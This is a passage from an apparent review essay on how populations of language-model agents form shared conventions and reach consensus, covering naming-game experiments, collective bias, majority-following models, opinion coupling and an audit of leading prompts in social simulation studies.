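| 1 | A to B | Q (invented) | Q | Q | – | – |
| 2 | C to D | M (invented) | Q | Q | M | M |
| 3 | A to C | Q | Q | Q | M, Q | M |
| 4 | B to C | Q (match) | Q | Q | Q | M |
| 5 | C to D | Q | Q | Q | Q | M, Q |
| 6 | D to B | Q (match) | Q | Q | Q | Q |

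After step 2, A and B share one name, while C and D share another. If the agents only met their first partners, the group would stay split. It reaches agreement because the partners change: C hears Q from A, then hears it again from B and drops M. Chance also affects the outcome. At step 6, D has both names and could have said M. B would then have added M to its list, and the game would have continued. After step 2, M was as likely to win as Q because two agents held each name. No agent chose Q and no rule specified it, so this is self-organisation by the definition used so far.

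### The version for language models

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) replaced the simple programs with language models. The prompt describes a 100-round "partnership game" in which Player 1 and Player 2 each pick a name at the same time. If the names match, both players gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50. Each player aims to maximise its own points. The prompt then lists both players' choices and points from the agent's last five rounds. The model must pick a name for Player 1 before giving its reasons, so that the reasoning cannot sway the choice. The scaffold shuffles the order of the names every time.

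The prompt never mentions a group. An agent plays a new, randomly chosen partner in each round, but every partner is labelled Player 2 in the prompt, so the history looks like a long game against one opponent. Agents earn points for matching their current partner and none for agreement across the group.

The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. In groups of 24 with ten letters to choose from, the agents settled on a single letter with every model, and all except the Llama 2 groups did so by population round 15. The same team's later work defines a population round as as many pairings as there are agents. If that definition applies here, 15 rounds is about 30 turns per agent. Llama 3 agents also settled on a single letter in groups of 200 or with the whole alphabet to choose from.

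The whole-alphabet result is weak evidence that interaction produced the agreement. Ashery and colleagues found that Llama 3 agents overwhelmingly picked A before any interaction, and the groups then settled on A. Copies of one model would have agreed on that letter without interacting. The ten-letter set excludes A, so this preference doesn't affect it.

### Collective bias and committed minorities

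If the names are equivalent, each should win equally often over many runs. The researchers tested this with just two letters, Q and M. They first had agents with no history choose between them, thousands of times per model, and found no significant preference. They then had groups of 24 agents play the game, 40 times per model. M won far more often than Q in three of the four models, an effect they call collective bias.

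They also tested how firmly an established convention holds. They filled every agent's memory with matches on one letter, then added a committed minority, a set of agents that always play the other letter. The last two columns of the table show the smallest number of committed agents that switched the whole group to their letter.

| Model | M chosen by agents with no history | Runs won by M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
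|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

The paper reports collective bias in all four models, but the evidence for Claude is weak. A fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as Claude's 26 to 14 about 8% of the time, which misses the 5% threshold that the researchers applied to single agents. Llama 3's result for another pair, F and J, also misses that threshold, with F winning 24 of 40 runs. The effect is clear for Llama 3 with Q and M, and it is not an amplified first preference, since agents with no history leaned very slightly towards Q.

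The bias comes from how the model responds to an agent's history. After one match, Llama 3.1 agents repeated the winning letter 99.4% of the time, and after one mismatch they switched 97.3% of the time, with no overall lean to either letter. A lean appeared after two mismatches. Agents that played Q against M and then M against Q chose M 55% of the time. Agents with the mirror-image history chose M 85% of the time, when they would have chosen it 45% of the time if the model treated the letters alike. Slightly more matches are therefore on M, agents repeat it after matching, and the lean grows.

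So the agents are "unbiased when tested alone" only if the test gives them an empty history. Every copy of the model has the bias, and a researcher can detect it in a single agent by showing that agent two invented rounds. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) tested all 1,365 histories possible with two names and a five-round memory. They recorded the model's probability of choosing each name after each history, then used those probabilities to simulate whole groups without calling the model again.

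Interaction could strengthen or reverse an agent's initial preference, or create one where there was none. Single Llama agents choosing between "straight" and "gay" preferred "straight", but groups of six or more settled on "gay". The "misalignment" in the title refers only to this gap between individual and group preferences. City St George's, the London university where the project was based, stressed that the word does not refer to a departure from human values.

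Collective bias therefore passes Bedau's test for weak emergence, at least in small groups, because the winner follows from the table but finding it requires running the game. It is still a modest sort of group property, since the group magnifies a quirk that all its members share.

The results on committed minorities are harder to interpret because the thresholds vary so much. Theoretical models put the critical share between 10% and 40%, and an experiment with people found 25%. The agents' thresholds range from zero to 67%, so some require a majority. The researchers later wrote that their thresholds matched the human and theoretical ones, but a range this wide would match almost any prediction. The threshold also depends on where the committed agents sit in the network. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated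 10,000 agents on a network where a few agents had many more contacts than the rest. The median threshold was 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when their positions were random and 35% when they held the worst-connected ones.

### Did the code force the agents to agree?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) made two objections to the study by Ashery and colleagues. One is that the simulation code contains the pruning rule, for which they cite a line in the file NG_module.py. If a match deletes all of an agent's other names, later matches on the same name become more likely whatever the model does, and the model's "picking" that name is then trivial.

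The paper's methods do not support this. The language-model agents have no list to prune, because the scaffold offers them every name in every round and keeps a record of the last five rounds. Ashery and colleagues describe pruning only in the "Theoretical Model" section of the supplement, which covers the classic game they simulated for comparison. The notes in Barrie's own copy of the code, cjbarrie's *AI-norms*, list NG_module.py as one of two scripts that generate the theoretical model's data, and list a different script for running the language models. The line that Barrie and Törnberg cite therefore appears to belong to the comparison model.

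The results also support this. Llama 3.1 groups that began with every agent's memory full of Q switched from Q to M without any committed agents. This could not have happened under pruning, because every agent would have had only Q on its list.

Oddly, *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) does not say so. It defends the "inventory update rule" as an integral part of the naming game and says that the authors implemented it accordingly. Perhaps they meant the rolling five-round memory, but the wording seems to concede that they used a rule that their own methods do not contain.

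Some later experiments do have pruning in the code. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), the listener is a language model that sees its list and a proposed word, and answers yes or no to adding the word. On a yes, the program deletes every other word from both agents' lists. The program therefore produces much of any agreement in that design, and the objection would be strong there. But pruning did not guarantee agreement. One model, Phi-3, often answered no to words it already had. At the lowest randomness setting, a group of 150 Phi-3 agents was still using about seven words after 90,000 interactions.

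The language models almost always repeat a name that has just matched, so a milder form of the objection is that they behave as if they were pruning. But this habit is not enough to produce a shared name. Suppose that agents always repeat after a match and always switch after a mismatch. With two names, each agent then copies whatever its last partner played. When an agent on Q meets an agent on M, they swap letters, so the number of agents on each letter never changes and the group never agrees. The real groups do agree, so their agreement must depend on how the agents respond to longer and more mixed histories, which the code does not specify.

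The pruning objection therefore does not undermine any of the three findings, because the pruning rule was absent. The finding of collective bias would hold even if the rule had been present. As Ashery and colleagues point out in their reply, pruning treats all names alike, so it cannot explain why M beats Q. It also cannot explain why, in three of the models, overturning M takes more committed agents than overturning Q.

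### Do the agents recognise the game?

Barrie and Törnberg's other, more serious objection is that the models have probably trained on the large literature about the naming game and its relatives. An agent might recognise the set-up and reproduce the play described there. The outcome would look the same as a convention formed during the game, which is what they mean by "observationally equivalent".

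To test whether models have the relevant knowledge, Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the game's rules, without any history, and asked whether the set-up resembled a known theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. Each model answered ten times. GPT-4.1 labelled the answers, and the researchers checked the labels by hand. Most models identified a coordination game, in which players gain by choosing alike, and most answered that the best move after a success is to repeat it. Fewer predicted the convergence, though many did. In the one answer printed in full, GPT-4.1 does not mention the naming game but predicts rapid convergence on one repeated action.

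The test shows that the models have the knowledge, but not that the agents use it when they play. A later audit used similar questions to test for knowledge of hundreds of other simulations. The question about convergence also presupposes that the game will converge, and a model doesn't need game theory in its training data to work out that it should repeat a choice that has just earned 100 points. Still, Ashery and colleagues recognise that the danger is real. In their reply, they say that when they tried the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can refuse, most models said they were basing their choices on the published literature.

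Their main answer is that the models mistook the game for a different one. GPT-4.1's forecast described two players who find a common choice and keep to it. Ashery and colleagues asked eight models, five times each, whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. In a large group, keeping to the first successful choice would prevent agreement, because A and B in the example above would keep Q for ever, and C and D would keep M. The actual agents did not do this. A Llama 3.1 agent that had matched on Q and then met a partner playing M switched to M 94% of the time.

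The reply also argues that agents' responses to committed minorities contradict the idea that they follow a memorised script. The agents gave up the established name in these experiments. Agents that remembered how the game is supposed to end would have kept it, since the standard advice is to keep a winning convention.

This is a good argument that the agents are not recalling an outcome, but they could still be recalling a strategy. If a model has learned from its training text to adjust to what its partner has been doing, committed minorities will succeed because of that remembered strategy. If agents only copied their last partner, a single committed agent would eventually convert them all, because they would just pass names among themselves and it would never adopt theirs. Llama 3.1 groups needed ten committed agents out of 24 to give up M, so these agents were clearly weighing more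 than the last round. The thresholds do not show whether they learned to do so from game theory or from general practice at reading records of wins and losses.

The same applies to the finding that a group reaches agreement. Any of the models may have remembered how to play the naming game from training, although none can have remembered which letter this group would settle on.

If agents recall a strategy from training, that only slightly weakens the claim that the group organised itself. Barrie and Törnberg note that prior learning affects people too, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games. A group of economics students who settled on a name would still have formed a convention by interacting, wherever they had learned to play. Recall weakens the claim that language models behave as human groups do much more, because a model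 may match the human results by having read them.

Collective bias is the result that is hardest to explain as recall. The literature on the naming game predicts that equivalent names will win equally often, so it gives the models no favourite to recall. Ashery and colleagues also found a bias with pairs of random six-character strings and with two rewritten prompts, though they ran these checks only on Llama 3. The direction of the bias varies between models. Flint and colleagues found that when groups had to choose between "her" and "his", those running on QwQ-32B and Phi-4 settled on "her", and those running on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same first preferences. Training must have produced these biases somehow, but not by teaching the models the results of the experiment.

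### The same agents with different partners

The best evidence that interaction matters comes from simulations that change only which agents meet. Passaro and colleagues simulated groups of 1,000 to 100,000 agents using the probability tables that Flint's team had extracted. Every agent running on a given model had the same table in every condition, so any knowledge it could recall was also the same.

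With Llama 3.1 and the words "young" and "old", groups in which any two agents could meet never reached consensus, but every run did when each agent had four fixed neighbours. When the researchers kept four contacts per agent but reshuffled them before each interaction, none of the 300 runs at each group size reached consensus. Consensus therefore depended on agents repeatedly meeting the same few neighbours, with whom they could build up a shared history.

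The network could even change which word a group settled on. GPT-4o groups choosing between "she" and "he" always settled on "she" when 10,000 agents mixed freely, but they settled on "he" in 95% of runs when each agent had four fixed neighbours. If the agents were reproducing an outcome they remembered, changing their neighbours should not have changed the result.

These cases are exceptions. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus, the same word won most runs on every network. Groups with fixed neighbours also failed to agree on a second stuck pair, "more" and "less", except in a tenth of the smallest groups. For most pairs, the model's table determines the winner almost regardless of who meets whom, but the exceptions show that the outcome is not simply stored in the model.

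### An experiment to separate recall from interaction

None of this tests whether the agents are recalling a strategy. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the game with strange symbols would help, because a model could still recognise its structure. They suggest inventing a game that isn't in any model's training data, but admit that one worth studying would be hard to find. A simpler test might be to keep the existing game but set it up so that the usual strategy fails.

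The experiment could use Llama 3 with F and J, since either letter can win. The prompt would still describe a partnership game and show the last five rounds, but it would omit the two rules about points, so agents would have to infer them from the history. In half of the groups, a match would earn 100 points and a mismatch would lose 50, as before. The other half would have these payoffs reversed. Agents playing a coordination game from memory would keep repeating matched names even as they lost points, so recall would be the likely reason if the reversed groups still settled on one letter. Agents following the evidence would learn to avoid matched names in those groups, so if only the ordinary groups settled on one letter, the agents would be responding to the points.

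A replay condition would test whether interaction produces the convention. Each of 24 isolated agents would receive a partner's recorded moves from an earlier run, with a different run for each agent, and the scaffold would score the agent's choices against those moves. The agents would see histories as orderly as those in live runs, but their choices would not affect any other agent. If the convention came from the model alone, the isolated agents would agree with one another about as often as agents in a live group do. If it came from interaction, each agent would follow the convention of the run that supplied its history, and the agents would split between F and J in roughly the same proportion as the earlier runs.

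The second result seems likely, at least under the original rules. After two matches on Q, a Llama 3.1 agent chooses Q 99% of the time, and after two matches on M it almost always chooses M. The reversed groups are harder to predict, but testing them with Flint and colleagues' method would take little compute. Two tables of 1,365 probabilities, one for each way of awarding points, would cover every condition.

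## Group agreement without a reward, and whether one agent's responses predict it

Agents in the naming game earned points for matching their partners. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia removed this reward in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in August 2026). They had groups of up to 1,000 agents choose between two meaningless letters. Many groups still became unanimous, and a formula with one adjustable number described how agents responded to the majority.

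If such a formula works in general, researchers could predict what a group will do by testing one agent. In Dolan's (2026) *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, De Marzo says that "a single measured number is enough to predict" a whole group's behaviour, but also that tests of individual models reveal little about how a whole population will behave. These statements seem to contradict each other, but they can both be true because they refer to different ways of testing a single agent.

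### Choosing between k and z

Half of the agents start with the opinion "k" and half with "z". At each step, the program picks one agent at random and shows it "the list of all your friends together with the opinion they support". Each friend has a random name. The prompt tells the agent to reply with the opinion it wants to support, and does not mention a score, the majority or any need to agree. The agent's own opinion is not on the list, and it has no memory of earlier steps. A run ends when all the agents agree or after an average of ten turns per agent.

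The program also swaps the two letters at random during the run, so that a shared fondness for k helps each side equally often.

In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agents became unanimous in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did. Llama 3 70B agents moved towards agreement but did not reach it in the time allowed.

The word "friends" might encourage agents to conform, so De Marzo and colleagues tried five wordings, some of which said "people" instead. GPT-4 Turbo's behaviour hardly changed, but Llama 3 70B behaved very differently under two of the five. In all five wordings, the list is the only information the agent has to go on, which also favours conformity.

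These groups are less clearly self-organised than those in the naming game because their interaction is not local. The scaffold shows every agent the state of the whole group on every turn, whereas an agent in the naming game saw only its own last five rounds. But no prompt or controller specifies which letter the group should agree on.

### The majority-following curve

The researchers describe the state of a group by its lead, *m* = (*N*₊ − *N*₋)/*N*, where *N*₊ and *N*₋ are the numbers of agents supporting each option. An even split has a lead of 0, and a group that unanimously supports the first option has a lead of 1. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent picks the first option is close to

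*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, and β, the majority force, sets how steep the curve is. An agent with a β of 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large β always joins the majority. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception and tended to go against small majorities.

Suppose that 60% of a group supports k, a lead of 0.2. If β is 0.5, each agent that gets a turn picks k 55% of the time, so the majority shrinks. If β is 1, it picks k about 60% of the time and the majority barely changes. If β is 3, it picks k 77% of the time and the majority grows. A lasting majority therefore requires a β above 1. Physicists use the same formula in a simple model of a magnet, where each atom tends to line up with the average direction of the others.

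Unanimity requires a larger β. Even when everyone else supports k, an agent picks z with a probability of about e^(−2β), or one in 400 if β is 3. At any given moment, a group of 50 such agents will usually have no dissenters, but a group of 1,000 will have two or three. De Marzo and colleagues put the threshold for unanimity at β = ½ ln *N*, where the expected number of dissenters is one. This threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

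### The group size at which agreement fails

For most of the models, β falls as the group grows, while the threshold for unanimity rises. The largest group that can be expected to agree is the size at which the two meet. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, measured β again with the same prompt and a partly different set of models. Under the looser criterion used in that paper, agreement fails only when β drops below 1 and no lasting majority can form.

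| Model | Size limit for unanimity (De Marzo and colleagues) | Size limit for a lasting majority (Itkin) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (Itkin: Llama 3.3 70B) | about 30 | about 1,600 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | about 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | about 1,600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | none found up to 1,000 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-chat | not tested | none |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 | not tested | none |

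The criterion makes a large difference. DeepSeek-chat has a steady β of about 1.9, enough to keep some 97% of a group on one letter at any size, but under the stricter criterion its limit would be only about 45 agents. A GPT-4o group slightly larger than 80 has not broken up either, as nearly all its agents still support the same letter. Itkin warns that the measurements overestimate β in small groups, so the exact sizes in the right-hand column are uncertain.

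Headlines overstate the evidence at 1,000 agents. De Marzo and colleagues timed one run of that size, with GPT-4 Turbo. Their result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is based on its β, which was still well above the threshold at 1,000. They also compare the agents' group-size limits with Dunbar's number, the 150 to 300 people an informal human group can supposedly hold. That comparison is loose because people in such groups maintain relationships with one another, while the agents only read a list.

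Researchers disagree about why β falls in larger groups. To test whether the models were failing to count, De Marzo and colleagues asked them for the most frequent letter in a sequence. With 501 letters in nearly equal numbers, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4o 76%, although GPT-3.5 Turbo is much worse at following a majority. They concluded that the decline comes from the social nature of the prompt. When Itkin added the totals for each opinion to the prompt, GPT-4o's β no longer fell as groups grew. Itkin concluded that the model has trouble reading a long list.

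Itkin also asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, and β stayed level as the list grew. Itkin counts this as supporting evidence, but it seems to be counterevidence, because a model that could not read a long list should have failed here too. The results are consistent if GPT-4o can find the majority when asked to, but does not reliably do so when asked only which opinion it supports. The limit would then come from how particular models tend to respond, and the newest models Itkin tested do not have it.

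### How far one opinion moves another

Opinions can also be numbers, which lets agents compromise as well as switch sides. In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, Yang (2026) gave agents opinions from 0 to 100, varied a neighbour's stated opinion while keeping everything else the same, and recorded the agent's updated opinion each time. The coupling gain, γ, is the slope of the line relating the agent's updated opinion to its neighbour's stated opinion. An agent with a gain of 0 ignores its neighbour, and one with a gain of 1 adopts the neighbour's opinion completely.

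The gain was 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 0.28 for Qwen 3.7 Max, 0.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.18 for GPT-5.5 and 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8. Rewording the prompt made little difference.

If two agents with a gain γ of 0.3 hold opinions of 20 and 80, each moves 30% of the way towards the other, so 20 becomes 38 and 80 becomes 62. The gap shrinks from 60 to 24 in one round and to 9.6 in the next. Each round multiplies the gap by 1 − 2γ, so the first round would shrink it to 42 with Claude's gain and to about 8 with DeepSeek's.

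This assumes that agents start each round from their current opinions. If they were also drawn back towards their original opinions, the gap would settle at about 32 instead of closing. Yang tested this in group discussions and found that Claude and GPT-5.5 agents, the ones whose opinions changed appreciably, gave almost no weight to their original opinions.

Yang also replaced the neighbour's opinion with a number attributed to no one. DeepSeek's gain was 0.50 with the unattributed number and 0.47 with a neighbour, and Claude's was 0.09 and 0.11. The agents therefore seem to treat a neighbour's opinion as evidence, much like any other number in the prompt. In a group, that number still comes from another agent, so agents do influence each other, but "peer pressure" is a misleading name for this influence.

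### Averaging, or an answer the model already had

A group can converge because its members influence one another or because they all hold the same belief from training. Yang's test for telling these apart is to start the same group from different average opinions and see where it ends up:

final average = (1 − κ) × initial average + κ × *p*

Here *p* is the answer the model gives on its own, and κ is the strength of its pull. If κ is 0, the group keeps its initial average, which Yang counts as a genuine social dynamic. If κ is 1, the group ends at *p* wherever it started, and Yang calls the consensus an artefact.

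When asked what percentage of the Earth's surface is water, groups of Qwen agents ended at about 71, the correct answer, whether they started at 15 or 90. DeepSeek and Gemini groups stayed close to their initial averages, even when these were badly wrong. On debatable topics such as remote work and nuclear power, all four models in that part of the study averaged their opinions. But when the claim was that the Earth is flat, Claude and GPT-5.5 groups ended about 46 points below where they started. Separate copies of those models would have rejected the claim without discussion.

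Agents that ignored one another would also pass this test, because their average opinion would stay the same, so a researcher must also check that their opinions moved closer together. The test can also reject real effects of interaction. Llama 3.1 groups in the naming game ended on M even when every agent started on Q. By this test, that result would count as a shared belief, but the same agents had no preference for M before they interacted.

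The coupling gain predicted the behaviour of larger groups poorly. When six agents discussed a topic in ordinary prose, DeepSeek agents stayed far apart despite having the highest gain, while Claude and GPT-5.5 agents, with the lowest, nearly agreed. Before these discussions, Yang had measured how far a single agent moved towards a group that argued in prose, and this group pull was a better predictor. It was about 0.2 for Claude and GPT-5.5 and almost zero for the other three. Across 16 models, its correlation with the spread of opinions left at the end was −0.70, so it accounts for about half of the variation. A test of one agent can therefore predict how a group will behave, but only if the test resembles what the agent will encounter in the group.

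### Moral judgements in groups

In *MAEBE*, Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They asked six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, to rate 90 moral statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Some statements were about harming a few people to help many, and others about sacrifices for strangers. Each model first answered alone, 12 times per statement. Groups of six agents then discussed each statement in a shared chat for four rounds, and the researchers averaged their last answers. Some groups used one model throughout, and others had one agent from each model.

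The isolated agents and the agents in groups were all told that they belonged to a group and should consider the other agents' responses, so the two conditions differed only in whether the agents interacted. For most models, the groups' scores did not match those of the isolated agents, and groups often moved towards the ends of the scale. Mixed groups' scores also did not match the average of their members' isolated scores.

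Erisken and colleagues conclude that a group's moral preferences are not directly predictable from isolated agents. But they tested only one kind of prediction, that a group would score the same as its members did alone, and it failed. Some other measurement of a single agent might still predict the group's preferences.

The convergence within groups is also weak evidence of self-organisation, because the researchers chose a prompt that made most groups settle on one answer by the fourth round. The shift towards the ends of the scale is more interesting, because the researchers did not ask for it in the prompt.

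Another model classified the reasons the agents gave for their answers and attributed convergence to peer pressure in 62.8% of Claude's relevant responses, 24.8% of GPT's, 10.1% of Qwen's, 4.3% of DeepSeek's and 0.2% of Gemini's. An agent's stated reason may not be what changed its answer. Qwen 2.5 7B, the Qwen model in these groups, seldom cited its peers, yet in Yang's study it had a group pull of 0.51, more than twice that of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

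### Answers and responses

The results do not conflict, because Erisken and colleagues recorded what agents answer alone, while Yang and De Marzo's team recorded how agents respond to others. An agent's answer alone is only one point on the curve of how it responds to others, and the group's behaviour depends on the whole curve. Flint and colleagues found the same with payoffs. An agent's responses to every possible history predicted the group's choice, but its first choice did not.

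De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, combined the two kinds of information in one formula. They replaced the meaningless letters with 100 pairs of real opinions, on which models do have preferences, and added a bias *h* to the curve:

*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

The bias acts like an extra lead for the model's preferred opinion. For example, if β is 2 and *h* is 0.2, an agent that sees an evenly divided group picks its preferred opinion 69% of the time. A large group of such agents that starts evenly divided will end with about 99% on that opinion. But if more than about 72% start on the other opinion, about 94% will end on it, even though each agent would usually reject it in an evenly divided group.

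Gemma 3 27B behaved this way when choosing between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups of 50 that started evenly divided always moved to self-identification, but nearly all those that started with 90% on the other side stayed there. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the groups always ended on renewables because the bias was too strong to overcome. The researchers used β and *h* to calculate which pairs of options would allow a group to stay on its less preferred side. They checked 20 pairs for each of nine models, and the calculated boundary separated the two kinds of outcome well. In the three newer models they tested at different group sizes, β held steady or rose slightly in groups of up to 500, whereas it had declined in GPT-4o.

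Current models are still open to this kind of influence, within limits. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, had six models from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini families choose words to fill gaps in sentences. They told each model that other participants had all chosen a word it picked less often. When the model sometimes chose that word on its own, the word's share of the answers rose by 22 percentage points with one invented participant and by 49 with ten. When the word would have largely changed the sentence's meaning, the shift was almost zero. Conformity was therefore strongest where the model had little reason to prefer one answer, and the choice between k and z is an extreme case of that.

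A rule of this kind could also produce the more extreme moral scores in *MAEBE*, just as it turns a 69% preference into a 99% majority in the illustration. Nobody has yet checked this, but researchers could do so by showing an isolated agent many invented sets of five ratings with reasons, recording its responses and using them to simulate the discussions. The prediction would probably be less accurate than for letters, because an agent's response also depends on how persuasive the reasons are.

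### A real effect with a simple cause

A group effect can be real and still follow from a simple rule that each agent applies. If agents chose between k and z in isolation, with the letters swapped at random, they would split about equally. Unanimity among 1,000 agents must therefore come from interaction, and the curve shows how interaction produces it.

Predictability does matter for the stronger claim of emergence. A large group's agreement fails Bedau's test, because anyone who knows β and the size of the group can compare two numbers to predict whether the group will agree, without running a simulation. But when the group starts evenly divided, the winning letter depends on the order of the turns and on many random choices, and one has to work through them to find out which letter wins.

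Agents can also agree without a collective goal. In Öz's (2026) *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, De Marzo calls majority-following "a basic ingredient" and says the study does not show that agents can work together on complex tasks. An agent in these groups responds to one list at a time and remembers none of them. If the next list had a majority for the other letter, the agent would be just as likely to follow that majority.

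## An audit of 576 simulations and five repeated experiments

The prompt in the k-and-z experiment never mentioned agreement, but some prompts ask for the behaviour that the experimenters later report. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audits 576 simulations of social behaviour to find out how common this is, then repeats five of them with more neutral designs. It concludes that many "emergent" behaviours are artefacts of method. Its evidence of leading prompts is good, but the repeated experiments support a weaker conclusion, because most of the effects changed in size but did not disappear.

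### Six requirements

The name PIMMUR comes from the initials of six requirements, which the team drew up after a pilot review of 39 papers.

| Requirement | What it asks for | Example of a breach | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or values | Agents differ only in their names and numbers of friends | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do | A prompt announces that ten peers chose option A, but the experimenter made the peers up | 92.6% |
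| Memory | Agents keep and update a record of what has happened | Agents reword a message and pass it on without relating it to anything they already believe | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt contains only what the simulation needs | A prompt tells agents to show confirmation bias, the habit of trusting claims that fit one's beliefs | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Models cannot tell from the prompt what the experimenter is studying | Agents play Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s so famous that models easily recognise it | 37.7% |
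| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data on people | Researchers compare the agents' friendships only with an idealised theory | 36.1% |

Whether giving agents a character breaches minimal control depends on what the study tests. Giving most agents selfish personas breaches it in a general study of whether groups share costs, but not in a study of how selfish people behave.

### What the audit found

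The team registered its plan in June 2026 and amended it once before screening began. It searched four databases for papers from December 2022 to May 2026 and found 2,575 records. Of these, 350 papers qualified, reporting 576 studies. Three language models screened the records by majority vote, and their decisions matched those of two human reviewers on 97 of 100 sampled records.

Of the 576 studies, 91.1% broke at least one requirement and 14 (2.4%) met all six. The rest broke none that the team could check, but left out some necessary information. The percentages in the table also exclude missing information, so the team treats them as upper bounds.

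To test unawareness, the team showed the original instructions to six models released in 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked each to identify the experiment and the social phenomenon under study. The models were right in 65.2% of cases. They recognised about 95% of bargaining games but only 25% of open-ended societies.

In the pilot review, five earlier models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4, recognised 50.8% of the experiments. The team concludes that the problem grows as models become more capable. This is plausible, but the sample also changed, from 39 papers to 576 studies. Recognition depends heavily on the type of experiment, so a different mix could account for some or all of the rise. Testing the newer models on the 39 pilot papers would show how much of the rise is due to the models.

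The team used the same six models to look for leading prompts. Each model read a study's prompts and stated goal, then judged whether the prompts steered agents towards that goal. On average, the models found steering in 50.6% of cases. The paper's abstract says these constraints "pre-determined the outcome", but the test cannot show this because the team did not run the studies without them.

The figure is also a rough estimate. GPT-5.6 found steering in 72% of the studies and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 27%. When the team compared the models with human judges on 33 simulations, agreement averaged 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models often counted personality traits as steering when the human judges did not.

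### The five experiments

The team chose five experiments that had complete public code, broke either minimal control or unawareness, and came with claims about human behaviour, so these five are not a representative sample of the 576. According to the abstract, reported effects "often vanish or reverse" under the stricter designs. Overall, though, three effects weakened, one strengthened and one held.

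The first experiment simulated the spread of fake news. Two of 30 agents started out believing a false story. In each of 20 rounds, every agent talked to three others and decided whether to believe it. The original study reported that the spread depended on the story's topic and the agents' personalities, as it does among people. Its prompt included an instruction that the team removed, paraphrased here.

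| Original instruction | Neutral version |
|---|---|
| Update your opinion of the story, using your earlier opinion and what you have heard from others. People often show confirmation bias, so you should too: favour information that fits your beliefs and doubt information that contradicts them. | Update your opinion of the story, using your earlier opinion and what you have heard from others. |

Without the instruction, the share of agents that believed the story at the end fell from 56% to 33%. The published statistics contain an error, because a *t* value of 4.35 with 17 degrees of freedom implies a *P* value far below the reported 0.011, but the drop is significant with either *P* value. When the team reworded the prompts, the drop was 16 percentage points instead of 23.

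The confirmation-bias instruction greatly increased the number of agents who came to believe the story, even though 28 of the 30 began as non-believers and one would expect the bias to keep them sceptical. Agents given the instruction repeated it in their reasoning and then endorsed the story, whereas agents without it often asked for independent verification. Even without the instruction, the final share of believers was about five times the starting share. The original claim about topics may also hold, because agents in the neutral version were most sceptical of scientific stories.

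The second experiment tested the psychologist Fritz Heider's 1946 idea that people prefer their friendships to be consistent, so that a friend's friend is a friend and an enemy's enemy is also a friend. By this standard, three people are balanced if they are all friends, or if two are friends and the third is an enemy of both. A looser version also accepts three mutual enemies. *Large Language Models can Achieve Social Balance* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2024) applied the idea to groups of three agents, each with a positive or negative view of the other two. That makes six views and 2⁶ = 64 possible starting points, of which only five are balanced even by the looser standard. In each of ten rounds, the agents received prompts describing how the others felt and chose whether their new view of a given agent would be negative or positive. In one setting, every group running on Llama 3 70B became balanced.

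The audit team used the same model but gave the agents names and personalities. Agents had to infer who liked whom from a group conversation, rather than read it in the prompt. They also described their views in their own words, which a program classed as positive or negative. The share of balanced outcomes fell from 60.7% to 34.4%.

That is still more than four times the share of starting points that are balanced, which is 8%. Some of the remaining balance may have come from general friendliness, since a group in which everyone likes everyone is balanced without any agent reasoning about enemies. The team noticed that agents often stayed friends with two agents who disliked each other, which goes against Heider's rules.

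In Cisneros-Velarde's own results, with the same model and the same rule for updating views, all the groups became balanced when the prompt asked for an "appraisal" of the other agent, but only 18.75% did when it asked for an "opinion". Changing that one word made a difference of 81 percentage points, compared with 26 for the audit team's whole redesign.

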